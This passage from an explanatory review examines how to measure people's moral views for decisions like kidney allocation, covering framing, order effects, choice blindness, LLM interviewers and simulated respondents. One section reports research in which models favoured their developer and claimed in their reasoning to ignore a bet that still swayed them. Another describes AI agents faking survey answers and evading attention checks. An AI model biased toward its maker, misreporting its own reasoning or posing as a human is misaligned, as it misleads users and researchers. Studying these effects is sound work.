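Psychologists have compared what people say with what they do by giving them small decisions that they believe are real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer would receive twenty painful electric shocks. In each round, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and spending the full £1 removed it. They could keep whatever was left, and a random draw would multiply it by up to ten. The other volunteer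 was in fact an actor, and the participants watched prerecorded films.

Participants in the real version of the experiment kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people only read about the situation and said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the real version kept some of the money, compared with 7% in the imagined one. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% expected participants to do less harm if the shocks were real.

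The two groups contained different people, so no participant acted against their own earlier answer. The questions also differed. The imagined version asked for a single decision about whether to give up the money, while the real one offered twenty small decisions, and it is easier to keep a little money each time than to say you would let a stranger suffer for £20. Adding detail to the imagined version narrowed the gap. In the most realistic version, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a mild shock themselves and went through all twenty rounds with imaginary money. They kept almost exactly as much as those who had real money. A short written description may therefore mislead mainly because it leaves out too much.

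This experiment set participants' own money against someone else's pain, whereas people who answer questions about kidney patients have nothing to gain. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) removed self-interest from the choice. Students entered a laboratory with five mice in one cage and one in another. An experimenter told them that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 who only imagined it, 34% said they would not press it.

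All the students had already rated ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several. Their ratings predicted what the second group said about the mice, but did not reliably predict what the first group did. In the first group, though, students who had approved of such sacrifices in the written dilemmas had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

Critics disputed what this showed, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant link in one group and none in the other does not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this, but said that the study was too small for that test. There was also little variation to predict, since only about 30 students in the real version did not press the button. Plunkett and Greene combined two ratings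 from the written dilemmas into one score and found a borderline link with the real choice. They added that such dilemmas are meant to show how people think, not to predict what a particular person will do. Bostyn and Roets rejected the combined score as statistically unsound but agreed that the dilemmas can be useful even if they do not predict behaviour.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that the students in the imagined version were asked "Would you press the button?", which asks them to predict their own behaviour, and were never asked what they *should* do about the mice. This is the most important objection for moral questionnaires. Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students believed in the shocks. Students in the real version said they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, but leaving out the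 most sceptical ones did not change the results.

Colman and colleagues had found the opposite. In their experiment, people could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, would lose a meal. Among British participants, 80% clicked when the meals were real, while 91% of those who imagined the choice said they would. For Chinese participants, the figures were 49% and 73%. In a later experiment with the same meals, people's judgements about what was right were related to what they did. Bostyn and Roets replied that the children gained meals overall whatever participants chose, and that the effects were weeks away and on another continent.

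Making the choice real made people more willing to redirect harm in one experiment and less willing in another, so a designer cannot correct hypothetical answers by shifting them all in the same direction.

Behaviour is not obviously the right standard, either. The people who kept £12.52 may well think they should have paid, and if so, their stated answer is the better guide to their moral judgement. But moral judgements can also change when a situation becomes real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, staged a small game show and asked who should press a button that would redirect a loss. More people thought that a player should press it than thought that a member of the audience should, the reverse of the pattern for an imagined version of the show. If people judge the real situation differently because they understand it better, their answers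 about an imagined one are a weaker guide to what they think is right.

### What a changed answer could mean

A response stability score does not show why someone's answers changed. Someone who switches from A to B halfway through ten sessions and then keeps choosing B scores 50%, as does someone who alternates between A and B. The order and type of the changes help distinguish between possible explanations.

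| Explanation | Expected pattern | What a designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Slips on all pairs, including easy ones, often after a quick answer | Add attention checks and treat slips as noise |
| A near tie | Switching on close pairs only | Offer "no preference" and ask how strong the preference is |
| Learning | One switch, which lasts | Begin with practice questions and give later answers more weight |
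| No settled preference | Repeated switching, even between firm opinions | Offer "unsure" and leave the question open |

Carelessness explains little of the inconsistency in the kidney surveys. Participants gave the same answer 99% of the time on easy pairs, which they would not have done by clicking at random. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. On divisive pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair with 10 and 20 years to gain, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Leaving out quick answers did not make the rest more consistent.

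Near ties explain the switching better. The researchers estimated how many points each participant would give the two patients, and people switched more when the scores were close (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). The test is partly circular, because a participant who kept switching between two patients would tend to get similar scores for them. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs shown once, and still found more switching when the scores were close. The number of differences between the patients matters less. Almost nobody switched on one easy pair, even though the patients differed in all five features.

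Boerstler and colleagues point out that even if a respondent is indifferent between two patients, the choice still matters to the patients, so someone has to decide how to break the tie. Near-indifference is also awkward for adaptive questionnaires that select close pairs because those pairs reveal the most about a person's weights.

There is some evidence that people learn what they value as they answer. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant had said that work hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about dependents when asked for their reasons. In the larger survey, about half of the 404 participants belonged to groups that relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a designer should keep the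 later answers, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the designer should keep the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues say that it is impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

Learning explains less of the change that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. They brought back 241 of their participants for a third round, on the assumption that a change made for a reason should last. Instead, participants who had crossed the midpoint of the scale from the first round to the second had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so these self-reports could miss some learning. Participants also had little to learn from in a week without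 new information.

Near ties do not fully explain those reversals either. A person who is torn should move only two points, from just below the midpoint to just above it, but the average reversal was 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Some participants apparently had no settled view and formed a fairly firm one each time. The same may be true of the 153 people in the larger kidney survey whose answers and models were both unstable, as the importance they gave to different features kept shifting. But these people also answered faster than those whose answers varied while their models stayed the same, so carelessness may have contributed.

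These explanations call for different treatment, so a designer needs to collect more than the choice. The simplest way to start is to repeat questions. If someone makes her usual choice 86% of the time, a single answer will miss it 14% of the time, but the majority of three independent answers will miss it only about 5% of the time. For someone who makes the usual choice 60% of the time, three answers reduce the error only from 40% to 35%, and the repeats are useful mainly for showing how weak the preference is. Repeats should be spread over several days, since people may remember an answer from ten minutes ago or still be in the same mood. Repeating questions also leaves less room for new ones.

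Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend asking people how confident they are. This takes a few seconds and can flag a doubtful answer on the first day, although someone who forms a firm new opinion each week may be confident every time. Questionnaires should also offer "no preference" and "unsure" as separate options. A respondent who thinks two patients have equal claims has made a moral judgement, which a lottery would respect, while one who cannot decide may need more information or time.

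A designer can also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. This comes closest to asking directly why their answers changed. But it may push people to invent a reason or defend whichever answer sounds better, so the designer should let them say they still do not know.

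## Does the way of asking change the answer?

People's answers can change from one day to the next, and even within minutes if a researcher rewords the question, asks it at a different point or changes the answer options. Survey researchers have measured these effects for decades in questions written by people. Questions written by a language model can have the same effects, and because the model responds to what people say, it can also influence them in ways a printed form can't.

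### Wording and answer options

American polls on AI give a simple example. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls of randomly sampled adults. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Negative views outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's poll but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Part of the gap probably comes from Pew's middle answer, which mildly positive people can choose. People may also expect AI to do good without feeling excited about it.

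Negative views were more common in all five polls, so that finding doesn't depend on the wording, but the ratio clearly does. The wording therefore matters for a kidney score, which needs exact weights.

### Framing

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different choices. In the best-known example, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this description, 72% chose the first programme. A second group read that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% of the group chose it.

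*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind on moral questions, with 49,564 participants. It measured the effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. At 0.22, a random reader of one version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect, so the disease problem is an extreme case.

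Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. Readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make it reasonable to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found evidence against this explanation. They gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. Everyone then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and the framing effect shrank because people's answers moved towards their first choices. If the effect came only from reading the numbers as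 minimums, it should have been just as large in the second problem.

### Order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to judge two trolley problems on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, someone flips a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor. Participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second (d = 0.62), a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Order mattered much less for pushing the hiker, which participants condemned either way, with average ratings of 5.5 and 5.2. People who had just condemned the push were apparently inclined to judge the switch in the same way.

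Neither expertise nor careful thought reduced these effects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest but were just as sensitive to framing and order. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were just as sensitive too, as were those who said they already had a stable opinion on such cases. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by asking people to think harder.

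Adaptive questionnaires make order effects harder to deal with. In a fixed questionnaire, the designer can show half the respondents the questions in reverse order. In an adaptive one, people with different values get different sequences, so an effect of the sequence can look like a difference in values.

### Defending an answer one did not give

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to test how well people recognise their own moral answers. In a park, 160 people rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One version of the survey covered general principles and the other current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had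 stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing the opposite statements next to their own ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

Participants missed 53% of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two they were shown. They often gave clear arguments for the view they had just rejected. They missed 31% of reversals even when their original rating was at one end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more reversals than others, but people who were politically active noticed more of the reversals on current issues.

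People often fail to notice that their answers have been altered, which psychologists call choice blindness. How often this happens depends on the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12% of altered answers in one experiment but 41% in another. The first experiment altered answers with a paper trick and the second with a computer, and people may be more likely to suspect a computer error. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of altered answers, but 72% of them still missed at least one of three.

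These experiments show that agreeing with a record of one's opinions, and even arguing for it, is weak evidence that the record is correct. They don't show that people have no moral views, since people who see a rating in their own handwriting have good reason to believe they meant it.

### What a language model adds

Suppose a language model interviews someone about kidney allocation, and she says that whoever has waited longest should come first. If the model then asks about a patient with young children, she may add an exception that would never have occurred to her if it had asked about a patient who misses appointments. She will probably feel more sympathy if the model describes the patient as "a devoted mother of three" rather than "a patient with three dependents". If it tells her that her answer was thoughtful, she may give more answers like it. At the end, it may write a summary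 of her views and ask whether she agrees.

Choice blindness suggests that a respondent may approve a summary that gets one of her views backwards. She expects the model to rephrase what she said, so unfamiliar wording won't make her suspicious. This is an inference, because none of the choice blindness experiments above tested summaries by a language model. A designer could test it by showing respondents two summaries, one of which reverses a single point, and asking which is theirs.

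There is less evidence about flattery. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they strengthened anyone's views. So an agreeable interviewer might not entrench a person's opinion, but it could still affect what they say next, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

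### A short conversation about a dilemma

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI model can shift people's values when the model isn't instructed to persuade them. In a preregistered study (the researchers recorded their plan in advance), 200 American adults went through three rounds. In each, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the poster, and rated 19 items from Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay.

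The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The researchers scored how much people prioritised personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. This score, based on ratings from 1 to 6, rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with the group that only read (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about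 others. The differences had almost disappeared in the third round, which involved a new dilemma and no AI and took only about six minutes.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the shift. Live models could raise new considerations, unlike the fixed text. Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the change may have come from extra thinking. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the individualism of the Western societies that produced most of their training data, but the study did not establish this. No group talked to a person, so a human interviewer might have had the same effect.

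### Why GATE found no shift

In GATE, by contrast, the way of asking seems to have made little difference to people's answers about stealing bread. Li and colleagues found that similar shares of people said yes to each test case whether they had answered GPT-4's questions or written a paragraph. The two studies differ in several ways, so both results could be right.

| | GATE | *Deflecting the Value Compass* |
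|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Asked the person questions | Discussed a dilemma with the person |
| What the researchers measured | Verdicts on specific cases | Relative importance of broad values |
| Measurement before the conversation | None | Same people, a few minutes earlier |
| Comparison group | Wrote down their own views | Read a fixed AI-written text |

Someone's priorities can shift a little without changing a yes to a no. GATE's check could also have missed a real effect. Only about 30 people in the bread task wrote paragraphs, so a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups on any one test case could have been chance. The shares would also have stayed the same if the questions had pushed equal numbers of people towards yes and towards no. GATE is reasonable evidence against a large shift in one direction, but not against smaller or mixed effects.

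### Does the model's own view leak into its questions?

The considerations a model raises may depend on its own values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values can affect their answers even when the user wants an unbiased answer. In one test, a user had to choose between an interesting job at one company and a duller, better-paid job at another, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. The researchers varied the companies' names.

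One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept a job offer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, with an average score of 60 out of 100 compared with 53. All the Claude models tested favoured Anthropic in this way. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

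Models did not reliably report such influence. In another test, a model had to estimate how many spots all the world's giraffes have, and was told that a bet would send money to a good cause if the number fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on that side about 90% of the time, compared with about half for an unbiased model. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

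The main tests did not include writing questionnaires, but choosing which considerations to ask about and how to word them is similar to choosing which papers to mention and how to describe them. This similarity suggests, but does not show, that a model that favours younger patients might ask questions that make youth seem important. Slanted questions would matter only if they changed people's answers.

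### Slight hints and open persuasion

How much a slant changes people's answers depends heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

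Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could have been chance. The hints were rare and short. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

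A questionnaire differs from both situations. It always raises the topic, so the influence can't be rare, but the model asking the questions is not normally trying to win an argument. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted interviewer could plausibly have an effect of similar size, which is too small for a respondent to notice but large enough to bias a survey.

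### What designers can do

A designer can ask about the same choice in terms of survivors and in terms of deaths. If a respondent's choice changes with the wording, it should count as a weak preference in the model. The designer should ask the two versions on different days, because people's second answers drift towards their first. Averaging the versions makes the result less dependent on one wording, but it can't show which wording better reflects what people think.

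**Counterbalancing the order** means that half of the respondents see question A first and the other half see question B first. In the boxcar experiment, this gives the switch an average rating of 3.7, between the two extremes. Counterbalancing protects comparisons between groups from the order effect, but each person's answers still contain it, so the method helps much less when the aim is to model an individual. An ordinary program should do the randomising rather than a language model. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, it mostly chose the ones it had rated higher (a correlation of 0.82). With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

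Using more than one model to write the questions helps when the models lean in different directions, as they did in the job test. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal concerns in the study by Rahman and colleagues, so using all three would not have cancelled the shift. Including some questions written by people, or assembled from a list of features, would give a more independent comparison.

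**Limiting what the model knows.** Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers labelled with the names of the models that had supposedly written them. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Claude's choices but not from those of OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, worked for both. By the same reasoning, a designer who doesn't want a questionnaire's sponsor to affect the questions should not tell the model who the sponsor is.

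Rahman and colleagues suggest recording people's values before the conversation or asking again later. A delay would probably have been enough in their own study, but it would not be enough against deliberate persuasion. In an experiment they cite by Teng and colleagues, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had an effect for two weeks. Asking respondents whether the model seemed fair is not a substitute, because people's opinions of the AI in the study by Rahman and colleagues did not predict how far their values had shifted.

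A control group is the most direct check on whether the questioning changed people's answers. Some respondents, chosen at random, skip the conversation or answer a fixed questionnaire, and everyone then judges the same test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, researchers need about 100 people in each group. For a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, they need about 13,600 in each. They need fewer if they also measure everyone beforehand, because they can then look at how much each person changed.

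People who take the questionnaire may answer differently from the control group even if the questionnaire is sound. Replacing "200 saved" with "400 die" gives people no new information, so if their answers change, the answers to at least one version are wrong. But a question about a patient's children may remind people of something they care about, and then the control group's answers could be the less reliable ones. To find out whether such reminders explain the difference, a designer can give the control group a plain list of the considerations that came up in the conversations and let them answer again. If the two groups then agree, the considerations probably caused the difference. If not, the wording or the conversation itself is a more likely cause.

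## Who answers, and can a model answer in people's place?

A well-worded question still gives a misleading result if the wrong people answer it. Suppose the US transplant network wants to know how many Americans would put waiting time ahead of years of life gained. It could post the question on a website, pay people to answer it, contact a random sample of adults, or ask patients waiting for a kidney. Each approach could produce a different figure, even with identical wording.

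### Four ways to find respondents

Self-selected samples, such as the Moral Machine's, consist of people who come across a survey and choose to answer it. These samples can be huge and cost little. Researchers can use them to learn which considerations people raise and, if the options are randomised, which features affect participants' answers. They can't use them to estimate what share of the public holds a view, because nobody knows who saw the survey and ignored it. *Generative AI use before medical visits* reports a Polish survey that spread through Instagram after the researchers approached 15 accounts directly. Another 101 accounts shared it, and the researchers could not work out how many people had seen it.

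Paid online panels are lists of people who have signed up to take surveys for money. Researchers can set quotas so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education, but the sample may still differ from the population on traits without quotas. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that some panel members take so many surveys that they are effectively professionals, who may differ from other people. Panels are well suited to experiments, such as testing whether two wordings get different answers, but less suited to estimating exact percentages.

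In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because researchers pick addresses at random. Of the four methods, only this one has a calculable margin of error. If 60% of the public would put waiting time first, a random sample of 100 people will typically miss that figure by about 4.9 percentage points, and a sample of 400 would halve that error. The calculation doesn't include the error from people who refuse to take part.

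Researchers need to recruit affected groups separately. Fewer than one American adult in 2,000 is waiting for a transplant, so a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably include none. Patients know what waiting is like and may raise objections that would not occur to anyone else. They also have a stake in the result. Someone who has waited eight years has a selfish reason, as well as any moral one, to want waiting time to count towards priority. How much such answers should count in a joint decision is a separate problem.

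### How reweighting works

Researchers can partly correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Suppose 1,000 people answer the waiting-time question online, and 800 of them are under 40, although only 40% of adults are. Suppose also that 70% of the younger respondents put waiting time first, compared with 40% of the older ones.

Unweighted: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

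Reweighted: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%

Each younger person now counts as 0.4 / 0.8 = half a respondent, and each older person as 0.6 / 0.2 = three. The result depends heavily on the 200 older people, which makes it less precise. The usual estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the actual number of respondents.

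The correction also assumes that the older people who answered resemble the older people who didn't. If many of those who answered came to the website because they needed a kidney, tripling their weight could make the estimate worse. Weighting cannot represent a group with no respondents.

Surveys regularly leave out several groups. Online surveys miss people who are offline, and many miss people who don't speak the researchers' language. GATE, for example, recruited only English speakers. Anthropic's interviews avoided the language problem but left out everyone without a Claude account. Surveys usually recruit adults, although kidney allocation and road safety also affect children. Teenagers could answer some of the questions, but an adult has to speak for a small child. Future people can't answer at all, so anyone who speaks for them is arguing about their interests rather than reporting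 their opinions.

### Asking a model to play the respondent

Researchers can prompt a language model to answer as any kind of person, which makes it a tempting way to fill such gaps. In the simplest version, they tell the model that it is, say, a woman in her thirties with a degree and a low income, show it a survey question and record its choice. They repeat this with many descriptions that together match the population. The answers form what is called a silicon sample.

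*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of having a model answer in people's place to work by Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced broad patterns in US political surveys this way. Critics soon found that simulated answers misrepresented differences between groups and changed with the order and labelling of the options. Later researchers have given models much more information about each person, such as hundreds of their earlier answers or the transcript of a long interview, and often call the result a digital twin.

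### Predicting averages

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measure of how well models predict a population's answers. They asked sixteen models what percentage of a population would choose each option. A model is "worth" 20 respondents if its estimates are, on average, as accurate as those from polling 20 random people.

On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were as accurate as random samples of 6 to 23 respondents. A sample of 23 would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 10 points. The models matched samples of 7 to 49 on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, which were too recent for any of them to have seen the results. These newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better.

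Even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations that are less present online. So the models are weakest for some of the people online surveys miss. Combining several models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, and when the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

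Models were much better at predicting how groups had answered a poll when they were given its overall result. When Bang and colleagues gave the strongest model this result, its estimates for groups such as young voters became as accurate as a survey of 163 group members, up from 27. Most of the new polls were about politics, though, and moral trade-offs may be harder or easier to predict.

### Predicting individuals

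A model can get people's average answer right without being able to predict any particular person's. In the current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

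| Prediction based on | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given a demographic description, the model predicted people's answers barely better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Given the interview and survey answers, its accuracy was about two thirds of the way from that baseline to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The interviews made some answers easier to predict, since they stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. In games with real money, the interview and survey answers didn't improve the predictions, and the model predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did.

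In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much weaker results. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between person and twin was 0.20, so the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people. On a score where 100% is a perfect match, the twins reached 74.8%. The same model with no information about the person reached 73.4%, and random answers reached 62.9%.

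The two studies are compatible. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better in their tests, so the difference in results probably comes more from the questions. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions came from new experiments that had little to do with the information used to build the twins, while the interviews in the other study covered many of the same topics as its survey. A twin built from someone's views on politics and family may therefore poorly predict how that person would choose between two kidney patients.

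The errors were also systematic. The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that richer information reduced most such distortions by about half but didn't remove any of them.

### Minorities and combinations of views

The percentage of people who hold each of two preferences doesn't show whether the same people hold both. If half the public wants priority for children and half wants priority for past kidney donors, the same half could want both, or everyone could want exactly one. A committee looking for a compromise would face a very different public in each case.

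Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated people hold realistic combinations of views. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers to 100 questions, and compared that distance with the distance to the nearest other real person. Their score focuses on the people who are hardest to match, and a score of 1 means the simulation is as good as a second sample of real people. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, which is worse than the 1.16 scored by a program that drew each answer separately from the percentages of real people who gave it, ignoring any connections between questions. Stronger models and longer prompts sometimes did better than this program, but none matched a statistical model that also used the links between pairs of questions.

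People with unusual combinations of views are therefore the most likely to disappear from simulated answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) develops a way to generate more coherent respondents. Its ethics statement still warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

### Giving a model a set of values

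Someone's morals are hard to predict from their demographics, so Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, prompted seven models with values instead. For each of Schwartz's ten values, such as power, they told the models to imagine being a person who greatly values it. The models then filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality.

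The values related to one another much as they do in people, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The links between values and behaviour matched the human pattern less consistently, with average correlations ranging from 0.39 for helping and sharing to 0.78 for a game about giving to charity. About half of people have no single dominant value, and the simulated population was most realistic when a model with no value instructions represented that half.

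These results concern patterns across a population, which the models may have learned from decades of published research on Schwartz's theory. The study did not test whether a model given one person's values would make that person's choices. GATE had already given reason for doubt in 2023, when its simulated people were a poor guide to real ones in the moral task, though not in the other two. Li and colleagues suggested that a one-line description may leave out too much of how people reason morally. A current model given a long interview might do better.

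### When the respondent is secretly a machine

Paid surveys give people a reason to let software answer for them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test whether it would be detected. The agent had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question asked for something few humans could do, such as reciting the US Constitution, it almost always declined. The kidney surveys used attention checks to remove careless people, but passing one is no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

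Westwood calculated that adding only 10 to 52 fake answers to any of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, a large panel company. Prolific also funded an audit that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest and that outsiders could not examine its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

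Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) later ran an independent test, reported in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection methods on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and few humans. The best one detected unnatural typing. Others included instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person can't see. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

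People who paste in text can also fail, so not every respondent who failed was an AI agent. But the failures did affect the results, because respondents who failed rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did (2.47 against 1.04). Contamination could therefore be especially misleading in research on how AI should behave.

One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid only $1, but that loss would not deter somebody who wanted to influence the result. Inexpensive tests are also less effective against people who take the survey themselves with help from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied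 or pasted text on a page with an open question.

The risk of fake responses also depends on how researchers recruit. Surveys with an open link are the most exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that collected 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, most of them suspected fakes. Selecting people by address leaves far less room for fakes, and interviewing them face to face leaves almost none.

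### Where simulation helps and where it begs the question

Simulated answers are easiest to defend when real people will answer afterwards. A designer with thousands of generated items can use a model to find overlapping options, missing information or questions that everyone would answer the same way. Items that pass this first check may still confuse people, because the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies had more knowledge than the people they simulated, and a model may easily interpret wording that a person would find confusing.

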